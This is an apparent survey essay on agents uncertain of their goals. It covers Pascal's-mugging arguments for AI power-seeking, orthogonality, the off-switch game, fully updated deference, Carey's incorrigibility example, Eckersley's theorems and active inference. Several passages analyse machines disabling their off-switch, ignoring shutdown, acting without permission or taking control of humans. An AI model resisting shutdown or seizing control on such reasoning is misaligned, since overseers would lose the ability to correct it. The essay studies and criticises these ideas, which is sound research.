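Donatas's other reason for doubting any known goal is that something far more important might exist. He relies on Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies religious belief.

Suppose the wallet is worth 10 units of utility and the stranger has a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping his promise. If he promises 100 billion units, giving him the wallet has an expected value of 100 units, so an expected utility maximiser should hand it over. If the victim thinks the odds are worse than that, the stranger can promise more.

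Most people take this as a warning about expected utility, or about careless uses of it. *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* treats it as correct reasoning and makes the payoff infinite. Donatas cites Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Fitch's paradox of knowability, two results in logic, to argue that some truths may be unknowable. The claim that an outcome with infinite utility exists might be one of them, so its probability is above zero. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so this possibility outweighs every finite goal.

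In the earlier thread he denies that this is a vulnerability. The willingness to act on unknown probabilities leads people to make risky investments with high returns, run experiments and remove threats before they materialise. He thinks humans resist the mugger only because, unlike a highly advanced AI, they have no unavoidable urge to be rational.

Those activities have finite payoffs, however, and usually some evidence about the odds. An investor can look at how many similar companies succeeded. Nothing comparable is available for an unspecified outcome of infinite value, and the commenters raise several problems with it:

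- **Meaning:** That some truths are unknowable does not show that this particular statement might be true. "An outcome with infinite utility" may not be well enough defined to have a probability at all. Donatas asks for proof that the phrase is nonsense, but it is his argument that needs it to make sense.
- **Comparison:** Suppose seeking power gives an agent a 1% chance of an infinite payoff and doing nothing gives it one chance in a million. Both actions then have infinite expected utility, so the calculation doesn't favour seeking power. The agent could choose the action with the higher probability, but that would be an additional rule.
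- **Opposite signs:** An action might have a 99% chance of infinite positive utility and a 0.001% chance of infinite negative utility. Its expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.
- **Other decision rules:** An agent could consistently choose the action with the best median outcome. A one-in-a-billion chance does not affect the median, however large the payoff.

An agent's utility function may also have an upper limit. If it runs from 0 to 1, no outcome has infinite utility for that agent, and learning more about the universe will not change this. Donatas could reply that the agent might be wrong about its own utility function, but he would then have to answer the earlier question of why the agent should care about a goal it does not have.

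*God vs AI scientifically* agrees that one can answer Pascal's wager with an opposite wager. It claims that an agent that has evaluated all wagers and anti-wagers should still seek power, because it is always better to have more power. A commenter replies that the agent is left with the same goals and options it had before anyone mentioned a wager. More power is better if all else is equal, but getting it takes effort and resources that the agent could have spent on those goals.

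In the most sympathetic reply to the post on infinite utility, the commenter describes when something like the argument would work. The agent must plan for very valuable states that it has not yet discovered, and its prior must allow for unknown positive values without being heavily skewed towards negative ones. Under those conditions, power could well be the best way to reach such states. This seems right. The commenter adds that the argument would not apply to every agent, or even to every highly advanced AI.

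### When preparing pays

Suppose premise 3 is true, and an agent cares about pursuing its true goal, whatever that is. That leaves the question of whether it should prepare. Imagine that it has three candidate goals: to make many cups, to prevent cups, and to use as few resources as possible. It can build general-purpose machines now and decide later what to do with them. Without the machines, it can't affect the number of cups. The utilities in the table are illustrative and rest on the assumption that all three goals share a common scale.

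| Action | Goal: make many cups | Goal: prevent cups | Goal: use as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build the machines and make cups | 10 | −10 | −6 |
| Build the machines and prevent cups | −10 | 10 | −6 |
| Build the machines and leave them idle | 0 | 0 | −6 |

If the agent thinks each goal equally likely and will learn which is its own after building the machines, it should build them. It will use them to make cups or to prevent cups if either turns out to be its goal, for an average of (10 + 10 − 6) ÷ 3, or about 4.7, compared with 0 for building nothing. Both cup goals favour having the machines even though they are directly opposed, and this is the strongest part of Donatas's argument.

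If the agent will never learn its goal, it should not build the machines, because it would not know how to use them. Making cups would average (10 − 10 − 6) ÷ 3 = −2, as would preventing them or leaving the machines idle. With equal weights, building the machines is worthwhile only if the chance of later learning the goal is above 30%.

The weights matter too:

- If the agent is certain to learn its goal, it should build the machines unless the probability that it ought to use as little as possible is above 62.5%.
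- If it will never learn its goal but gives "make many cups" a 60% probability and the others 20% each, it should build the machines and make cups, for an average of 6 − 2 − 1.2 = 2.8. It is then acting on its best guess and is no longer preparing for every goal.
- If the penalty for using resources is −60 instead of −6, equal weights and certain learning give an average of about −13, so it should build nothing. As with the walker's two sets of values, expected utility theory does not say which scale is correct.

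When a commenter raised goals such as doing minimal work or using minimum resources, Donatas answered that they are not "rational goals". He means that logic alone leads to seeking power, whereas someone has to choose or assume any other goal. But he was supposed to prove that logic leads to seeking power, so he can't use that claim to exclude the counterexamples.

He could argue instead that an ignorant agent should give every goal the same weight as its opposite. The goals of using as little as possible and using as much as possible would then cancel out if the stakes were equal. The two cup goals would remain, and both favour preparing if the agent will learn which is its own. This is a more promising defence of premise 4, although logic does not require an agent to have this symmetrical prior. Another commenter asks about the goal "do not prepare". It also has an opposite, but an agent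 might have good evidence that one of the two is more likely.

The example also shows that finding a goal is different from seeking power, although Donatas writes that pursuing an unknown goal starts with finding it, "which is basically Power Seeking". If the agent could learn its goal before building anything, it would build the machines only if its goal was one of the cup goals. Its average would be (10 + 10 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 6.7, which is 2 more than if it built them first. It should therefore investigate first if doing so lowers its result by less than 2 units under each goal and the delay does no harm.

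A commenter on *God vs AI scientifically* imagines an AI whose goal is whatever someone has written in a letter on Mount Everest. The AI can discover what this goal is, as with the goals that *A testable approach to AI value alignment* describes, so it clearly has good reason to find the letter. It will need some money and equipment for the climb, but not unlimited power. Asking someone who has read the letter might take even fewer resources, and other writers argue that an uncertain agent should defer to people for roughly this reason.

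If the AI thinks only that there *might* be a letter, most of its expected value may still come from its current goal. It also has to decide how sure to be before it stops searching and acts, because it could always be wrong about what it has found.

### Turning common means into final goals

Roko Mijic, another LessWrong contributor, reached a similar position without starting from ignorance. He used the term "universal instrumental values" for the things a large majority of agents would pursue as means, and he proposed that people should adopt them as final goals. These values overlap heavily with Omohundro's drives. Mijic considered them more objective than a list of things humans happen to like, such as health, pleasure and knowledge.

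The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that agents pursue means in order to get something else. Almost any agent will find travel useful, but that does not mean anyone should drive around without a destination. He suspected that Mijic missed this by considering only means that appeal to humans, such as creativity. A commenter suggested, as a harsher example, that most agents might find it useful to destroy all agents with different goals. Another replied that this would usually take too many resources to be worth trying.

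Yudkowsky also argues that the proposal would make an agent count the same value twice. Suppose a chess player values $100 only because it would help her win one more game. If she then decides to value the money for its own sake too, as much as one win, she will count it as worth two wins. She might refuse to spend it on a tournament that would have given her one and a half wins.

Yudkowsky answers the claim of objectivity by arguing that a question can have a single correct answer without giving every agent a reason to care about it. Given a way of weighting possible agents, "How many agents would do this?" has a single correct answer, but so do "How much health is there in this region?" and "Is 91 a prime number?" He imagines creatures that care only about sorting pebbles into prime-numbered heaps and would consider it a decisive moral argument that 91 is 13 times 7. Mijic would agree with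 the arithmetic and ask why anyone should care, and a paperclip maximiser could ask the same about what most agents do.

Opposed goals cause a further problem, because an agent that wants more suffering and one that wants less both want resources, but each wants them for its own side. Either might prefer that everyone had fewer resources if the other side would gain more. Mijic clarified that he meant what each agent would want in isolation. That makes the agreement much less substantial, because agents that each want power for themselves do not share an aim.

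### Whether a clever agent would discover what to want

Moral realists believe that some things are worth pursuing regardless of what anyone wants. Some of them argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these things and start pursuing them. Like Donatas, they deny that an agent's present goal determines what it will eventually do. But they expect it to find specific goals, such as promoting happiness or preventing suffering, and not just to collect power.

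Realists compare ethics with other subjects. A machine clever enough to take over the world would presumably know mathematics and understand what is possible, so it would be odd if its reasoning failed only in ethics. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they can reflect on their instincts and reject some of them. Realists also doubt that imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves much. One can imagine a brilliant reasoner who is wrong only about evolution, but that is a poor reason to expect a superintelligent machine to reject evolution.

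The usual reply distinguishes procedural rationality, which involves weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, from substantive rationality, which involves responding correctly to what matters. A desire for nothing but paperclips may not lead to contradictions, as mathematical mistakes eventually do. If many incompatible sets of values are coherent, reasoning might lead each agent to whichever set is closest to the values it started with. Realists answer that reasoning can reveal new truths as well as make existing beliefs coherent.

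The dispute depends mainly on this disagreement about what reasoning can do. Even if the realists are right about it, they must also assume that knowing what is good would motivate the agent. A machine could know every moral truth and use this knowledge only to predict what humans will do.

Mijic defends a milder version of the realist view in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. He hopes that an AI with extensive knowledge of human moral opinions could work out who is correct, and he worries that constraining it too tightly would prevent this. Yudkowsky asks what code the AI would run to make that judgement, and where it would come from. Mijic answers that if people already knew, the AI wouldn't be smarter than they are. That is a reasonable answer about the details, but it does not show that every intelligent machine would contain such code.

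### Minds that these arguments would not move

Yudkowsky doubts that any argument could persuade every possible mind. A trillion bits can specify about two to the trillionth power minds, so he expects at least one of them to reject any given argument, however convincing it seems.

He then turns to how minds work physically. Suppose a transistor in some machine outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts an argument. One could build a nearly identical machine with a little grey man inside who resets the output to −3 volts at that moment, and it would obey the laws of physics just as the first does. On this view, whether a mind finds an argument compelling depends on how that mind is built.

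Yudkowsky suggests that people resist this conclusion because they imagine a reasonable ghost inside the machine that can read the code and reject it, when the AI is the code itself. Removing every assumption to get a perfectly impartial reasoner would leave something like a rock. This applies directly to Donatas's agent, which is supposed to reason its way to a goal from no assumptions.

Agents can disagree even when they follow the same rules of reasoning. Suppose two agents see someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red, and the other gives 2/7. Both answers can follow from Bayes' rule if the agents started with different priors. An agent asked to prepare for unknown goals also needs a prior over those goals, and the cup example shows how much depends on that prior.

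Donatas responds that "universally compelling arguments are impossible" is an assumption, while "they are possible" is not. Another commenter observes that the answer depends on what "universal" covers. No argument persuades stones, but rational agents that share their basic assumptions could agree about everything else. The dispute is about rational agents with different assumptions. Yudkowsky's grey man shows that for any argument, some machine would reject it, but a critic could say that a machine containing such a device is not fully rational.

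Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* meets this criticism better because it is about agents that are good at achieving their goals. He says that "efficiency" would be a more accurate word than "intelligence", and repeats this in a later version, *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*. He concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and makes exceptions much like Bostrom's for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex for it to handle. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

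Armstrong starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that can use any utility function and achieves its goals about as well as any agent could. AIXI cannot be computed, and its computable variants need enormous resources. But he imagines giving such an agent the task of designing a smaller one that could exist in the real world and would serve the same goal. If the larger agent can do this, an efficient real-world agent with that goal is possible.

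Someone who denies the thesis must therefore claim that for some goal G, no efficient real-world agent with G can exist. Then a designer with unlimited intelligence could not build one, a human society that spent a million years and vast resources trying would fail, and no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong considers these claims extraordinarily strong and asks for an example of such a goal.

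He argues separately against the idea that all superintelligent machines built by humans would converge on a few goals. The designers have goals of their own and would usually want the machine to share them. If they expected it to abandon those goals, they would try to prevent this. The machines would therefore converge only if the designers failed despite knowing about the danger and doing everything they could to avoid it. He also asks why a failed design should lead to one of a few particular goals, when accidents and bugs could just as easily produce a much wider range of goals.

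This is a strong case against premise 6 of Donatas's argument. His cup-making agent would have to abandon cups even if its designers had read all his posts and built it specifically to ignore them. However, Armstrong's argument about theoretical agents shows only what is possible, and is of little use for predicting which agents people are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes Armstrong for moving between the claim that such agents can exist and the stronger claim that high intelligence barely constrains an agent's goals.

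A commenter on *Alignment is not intelligent* distinguishes the goals a newly created intelligence might have from the goals the survivors would have after many intelligences had competed for resources for a long time. According to the orthogonality thesis, a new intelligence might have any goal. Competition would remove at least the obviously suicidal intelligences, and it could do so without any of them reasoning about unknown goals.

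## The view that an agent unsure of its goal should defer to others

The computer scientist Stuart Russell also starts from an agent that doesn't know its goal, but his agent doesn't disable its off-switch. He proposes that engineers build machines to satisfy human preferences rather than pursue fixed objectives. The machines would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

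The proposal responds to the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to survive. Russell's book *Human Compatible*, quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), argues that the objective of fetching coffee makes disabling the off-switch "a necessary subgoal". But if a robot is trying to do what its owner wants, her reaching for the switch is evidence that she doesn't want what it is doing.

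Russell is recommending a way to build machines, not claiming that every agent should defer. His argument gives a machine that is certain it wants paperclips no reason to defer. Even the machines he has in mind would defer as a means of satisfying someone's preferences.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) models the choice to defer as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that would give the human some utility U, but it doesn't know what U is. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

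Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while the human knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than the next best choice. In general, the robot's incentive to wait for a rational human is

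Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

The first term is what waiting adds compared with switching off, and the second is what it adds compared with acting. Here they are 6 and 4, so Δ = 4. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good should wait, because acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.9. The incentive disappears only when the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive.

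The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to wait only because the human's choice depends on U. A robot that can learn no more about U can replace all its probabilities with their average, which is 2, and behave exactly as if it knew that U was 2. If lightning controlled the switch instead, and turned the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot should disable the switch.

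### How reliable the human must be

The robot should account for human error. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. This exceeds the value of acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, the human must be wrong less than 5% of the time for waiting to be better. So when the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot inclined to act should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

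Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would have little idea when to stop it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

In their own model, the human errs mainly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

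Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C),

where π′(U) is how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and she responds more closely to what is at stake. The second term is what it would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

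*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Milli and co-authors (again including Russell) that a robot can serve an imperfectly rational person better by working out what she prefers than by following her literal instructions. If so, engineers who want the most helpful robot will sometimes want it to disobey.

If designers exaggerate the robot's uncertainty to get more deference, it asks more often but chooses worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that its choices worsened more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues more broadly that technical solutions to the problem of shutting machines down greatly reduce their performance.

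The basic game also assumes that:

- the robot's payoff is exactly the human's utility
- asking her costs nothing (in the example above, the robot should act without asking if the question costs more than 4)
- she knows everything relevant that the robot knows
- they play only once
- her decision is the robot's only source of information about U

Some critics doubt that the robot would want to learn. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticizes an earlier formulation of the game for leaving out learning, because the robot never finds out what the human prefers. The paper proposes a version in which the robot infers the human's utilities from the preferences she reveals.

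### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Yudkowsky's main objection, the problem of fully updated deference, is that a machine can learn what people want without letting them switch it off. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the machine starts making blue paperclips, a programmer screams and lunges for the off-switch.

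The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and gives the other two theories a 50% chance each. If it picks one, it can expect half of the utility it could get by knowing the answer, and if it makes equal amounts of both products, it gets half for certain. Suppose that people would achieve 60% of that utility if the machine let them switch it off and pursue their own goals. Shutdown would then be better than either of those options, but staying on and finding out which theory is right would be better still, because the machine could then get all of the utility.

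The same thing can happen in the off-switch game. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, study the human's past behaviour until it knew whether U was +10 or −10, and then decide. If the studying uses no resources and does no harm, this is worth 6, as much as waiting for a perfectly reliable human. If the human makes mistakes 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this possibility as an important limitation of their model.

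Yudkowsky adds that the machine can anticipate this. It can stop asking once it expects that no further evidence would be worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. If it expects to reach that point, it has reason to protect itself now so that it can act later. Engineers can't solve this by making human behaviour uninformative, because the machine would then also learn nothing from someone pressing the switch.

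In a reply published on Astral Codex Ten, Russell argues that "keep observing" is just another action. The machine might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes. Unless it is sure that observing is harmless, it should announce its plan and let people stop it. This is a good answer for a machine that cannot yet predict people's objections, but it gets weaker as the machine learns. Russell himself says that a machine certain of what the human will decide is indifferent between asking and acting.

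He also objects to the paperclip example, arguing that a machine could become certain that people want the universe full of paperclips only if its prior assigned zero probability to what they really want. A small error might not matter much. If acting on the machine's final view of human preferences gave people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, that would probably still be far more than they could achieve on their own.

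Yudkowsky expects a much larger error. He thinks that any preference-learning rule people currently know how to state would leave the machine with goals far from human values, even after it had collected all the evidence it considered worthwhile. A machine with a perfect rule still wouldn't let people switch it off, though they would have no need to.

The objection matters most if the machine can end up with a badly mistaken view of people's preferences that no evidence would correct, because it would then stop deferring while people still need it to defer. People lose little if the machine stops deferring after learning their preferences accurately.

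### Starting from the wrong assumptions

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can produce such a machine. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which the machine tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows.)

In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, but the machine considers each equally likely. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and a correctly programmed machine has good reason to listen to the human.

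But there is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever she recommends. It is still uncertain about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice.

There is a 5% chance (0.1 × 0.5) that the machine is faulty and the risky action loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. Even if the machine earned the maximum of 2 in every other case, the average would be negative. Adding a shutdown command between the machine's choice and the loss makes no difference, because the faulty machine expects to do better by ignoring it.

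Hard-coding the machine to obey the command does help. The human can then get 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. However, a faulty machine will bypass the point where she could stop it if it can find a way. Carey also considers giving the machine as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. In his simple version, this works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the machine's reward, and fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for example because the machine can reuse the switch's parts.

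Russell could say that the faulty machine's prior should have allowed for a wrong sign. Carey accepts that the off-switch theorems apply if the prior and reward function contain no errors, but people want an off-switch in case something has gone wrong. Reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable, so designers would need approximations, which could also contain mistakes. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify. This seems the better engineering advice, since the module could work even if the machine's beliefs about human values were wrong.

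### When each side knows something different

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the machine has the right goal and the human is perfectly rational, but each may know something the other doesn't. In one example, an assistant has some code that will delete unwanted files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

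| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average result is 1.

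They do better if the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking. When asked, she again refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So under the best policy for her, the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

If either side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3 because she can now veto the other type more precisely.

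Communication can also make the assistant defer more or less. If the assistant in the first example could tell her what kind of code it had, she would run it only when it worked, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2, and the assistant could always defer. But when the assistant can send only a limited number of messages, allowing it one more can make it defer less.

None of these assistants is trying to survive or harm anyone, and bypassing the human improves her average result. But anyone watching an assistant act without permission would have trouble telling whether it was acting on good private information or because of the kind of programming error Carey describes.

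### Goals that nobody can fully specify

So far, the human has known what she wants, or at least been able to recognise it. Peter Eckersley considers what a machine should do if people's own principles conflict. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts with results in population ethics, mainly by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, about which populations are better than others. One of them combines four plausible principles, which lead round in a circle:

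1. Take a population of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living doesn't make things worse.
2. If the added group is large enough, an equal population of the same total size, in which everyone has a very low but positive level of welfare, is at least as good as this unequal one.
3. Making everyone in that equal population slightly happier, and still equally happy, is an improvement.
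4. But the original very happy population is at least as good as any population with very low welfare, including this last one.

The first three steps imply that the last population is better than the original, which contradicts the fourth, so no complete and consistent ranking of populations can satisfy all four principles. Asking people for more examples of their preferences won't help a machine find such a ranking, because their answers reflect the same conflicting intuitions.

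Eckersley suggests leaving some comparisons uncertain, and proves two lower limits on how much uncertainty is needed. If the machine can treat two outcomes as incomparable, it must leave at least two comparisons in the circle uncertain. If it left only the fourth comparison uncertain, the first three would still determine the fourth, and the fourth principle would be false.

The other limit applies if the machine assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the four principles' chances of being broken add up to at least 100%. At least one principle must then have a 25% or greater chance of being broken. For a circle of n steps, this minimum is 1/n.

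These theorems are about rankings and do not show that an uncertain machine will defer to anyone. Someone can also avoid the uncertainty by rejecting one of the principles. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about which principle to give up.

He suggests that a torn machine could do nothing, choose at random, research the question further or ask for human supervision. But the human may be torn too. If the person in the off-switch game could only guess whether the action was good, she would be wrong half the time. Waiting would be worth 6 − 10 × 0.5 = 1, which is less than the 2 the robot gets by acting.

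Eckersley then offers two conjectures about how certainty affects a powerful agent's treatment of others. The "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that agents with mathematically certain, open-ended objectives that always favour more of something will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. The "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that agents with mathematically uncertain objectives will not do this unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He argues that agents unsure of what is right are more likely to tolerate others, and points out that totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty.

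The exception in the second conjecture may cover many cases. Both cup goals in the earlier example called for the same machines, so anyone competing for the materials to build them would threaten both goals. Fully updated deference is also a problem. If an agent has probabilities over several goals on a common scale and nothing left to learn, it will act as if it were certain that its goal is their weighted average.

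An agent that regards some outcomes as incomparable has no such average, so it may fit the conjecture better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences with uncertainty. However, Thornley's proposal for shutting agents down relies on incomplete preferences alone. *The Veto Variable* describes his agent as neutral between trajectories of different lengths, with no need to doubt its objective. Conitzer discusses making shutdown the machine's main goal, which doesn't require such doubt either, but he warns that the machine must not blow up the world to achieve this.

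### Why the advice differs

Donatas and Russell reach opposite conclusions partly because they disagree about whose goal is unknown. Donatas's agent is looking for its own goal and may not know anyone who could tell it what that goal is. Russell's machine is trying to satisfy people who already have preferences and can reveal at least some of them, so asking those people often takes less effort and is more useful than preparing for every possibility.

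An agent unsure of its goal should also consider whether gaining power would destroy its source of information about that goal. The AI whose goal is in a letter on Mount Everest shouldn't seize the mountain in a way that burns the letter. In the off-switch game, a robot that disables its switch and never hears from the human loses 4 units of expected utility.

If the robot could take control of the human and still learn everything it needed from her, it would no longer have this reason for restraint. Russell's machine would have another, because it is trying to maximise her utility and she would presumably hate being controlled. Suppose losing control lowers her utility by 3 units. If she is reliable, waiting is worth 6 units, while taking over and then learning the answer is worth 6 − 3 = 3. Donatas's agent has no reason to subtract those 3 units unless it already cares about her. A machine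 like Carey's, which has learned the wrong preferences, might not subtract them either.

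## The view that reducing uncertainty is itself a basic aim of agents

Russell's robot consults its owner because her answer will help it serve her. Reducing uncertainty has a more basic role in other theories. Some describe agents that value information even if they will never use it, and others hold that nothing could be intelligent without learning about its surroundings.

### Surprise and free energy

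The best known of these theories is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain how organisms perceive, act and stay alive. It starts from the fact that they keep themselves within a narrow range of conditions. A healthy person's body temperature is almost always close to 37°C, so a model of what that person normally senses would assign a very low probability to a body temperature of 30°C.

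The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is its probability under the model. Organisms that stay alive mostly avoid very surprising observations. Kenny (2025) explains in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* that, on this view, an organism acts as if it were maximising the evidence for its own continued existence. Surviving and handling uncertainty are then much the same task.

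An organism usually can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to add up every possible cause of what it senses. It can work instead with a quantity called variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprise:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here s is the hidden cause of the observation, q(s) is what the organism currently believes about that cause, and p(s|o) is what it would believe after updating perfectly by Bayes' rule. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The organism can compute F without knowing either term separately, because F also equals the average of ln q(s) − ln p(s, o) under its current beliefs.

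Suppose a mouse hears a rustle that could come from an owl or the wind. Before the noise, it gave the owl a probability of 0.1. An owl would make a rustle 80% of the time and the wind 20% of the time, so the rustle had a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 and a surprise of 1.35. If the mouse keeps its estimate for the owl at 0.1, its free energy is 1.47. Updating the estimate to about 0.31, as Bayes' rule requires, lowers its free energy to 1.35. The rustle alone is ambiguous, and *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (Friston, 2010) relies on prior beliefs of this kind to settle such ambiguities.

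The mouse cannot lower its free energy below 1.35 by changing its beliefs. To reduce future surprise, it has to act, for example by moving somewhere with fewer rustles.

### Acting to find things out

An agent that is deciding what to do doesn't yet know what it will observe. In active inference, the account of action that grew out of Friston's principle, it compares actions by their expected free energy:

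G(a) = E[−ln p̃(o)] − E[D(q(s|o,a) ‖ q(s|a))]

The first term covers the agent's preferences, which active inference represents as probabilities. An observation the agent likes has a high p̃(o), so the agent is in effect surprised when it doesn't get what it wants. The other term is the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects its beliefs about hidden states to change once it sees the result. The agent favours actions with low G, so it seeks both preferred outcomes and information.

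Suppose the mouse knows there is grain at one end of a barn, but not which end. It can stay where it is and nibble a seed, or climb a beam and see where the grain is. Its preferred probabilities are 0.4 for tasting the seed, 0.3 for seeing grain on the left and 0.3 for seeing grain on the right.

| Action | Expected surprise, given its preferences | Information gain | G | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
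| Stay and nibble | −ln 0.4 = 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 40% |
| Climb and look | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.51 | 60% |

The last column gives each action's probability, taken to be proportional to e^(−G), the usual rule if the agent has no other inclination. Without the information gain, the mouse would be more likely to stay. It would also be slightly more likely to stay if it were already 95% sure where the grain was, because looking would then bring an average gain of only 0.20 and have a G of 1.00.

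Now suppose that a cat will chase the mouse out of the barn for good as soon as the mouse has looked. Learning where the grain is then has no value of information in the ordinary sense, since it can't affect any later choice. But the formula still assigns a value of 0.69 to finding out, because it treats information as an end rather than a means.

Rearranging the formula makes the difference less clear. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows that G also equals "risk" plus "ambiguity". Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers, and ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would remain if it knew the hidden state. Ambiguity is zero for both of the mouse's actions. The risk of climbing is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3) = 0.51, and the risk of staying is ln(1 ÷ 0.4) = 0.92, so the totals are the same as before. This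 version has no separate term for curiosity. The mouse climbs because the observations it expects then match its preferences more closely, but it still gives up a seed for knowledge it can't use.

Friston favours the interpretation in which curiosity is basic. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes information gain as an intrinsic motivation and applies it to uncertainty about the current state of the world, the parameters of the agent's model, and the model's structure. In the paper's simulations, an agent has to discover the rule that determines which of three balls is the correct choice, and it can see a ball's colour only by looking directly at it. It therefore chooses where to look partly by how well the result would distinguish between possible rules.

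They also claim that "one cannot learn to be curious", because the information an action will provide depends on what the agent already believes, so no fixed rule that links observations to actions can capture it. This is a fair criticism of an agent that only repeats whatever has earned rewards in the past. It doesn't apply to expected utility theory, in which the value of a weather forecast also depends on what the walker believes.

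### The dark room

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that if organisms try to avoid surprise, it is hard to see why they don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. He concludes that perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of the same name, quotes his objection and tries to answer it.

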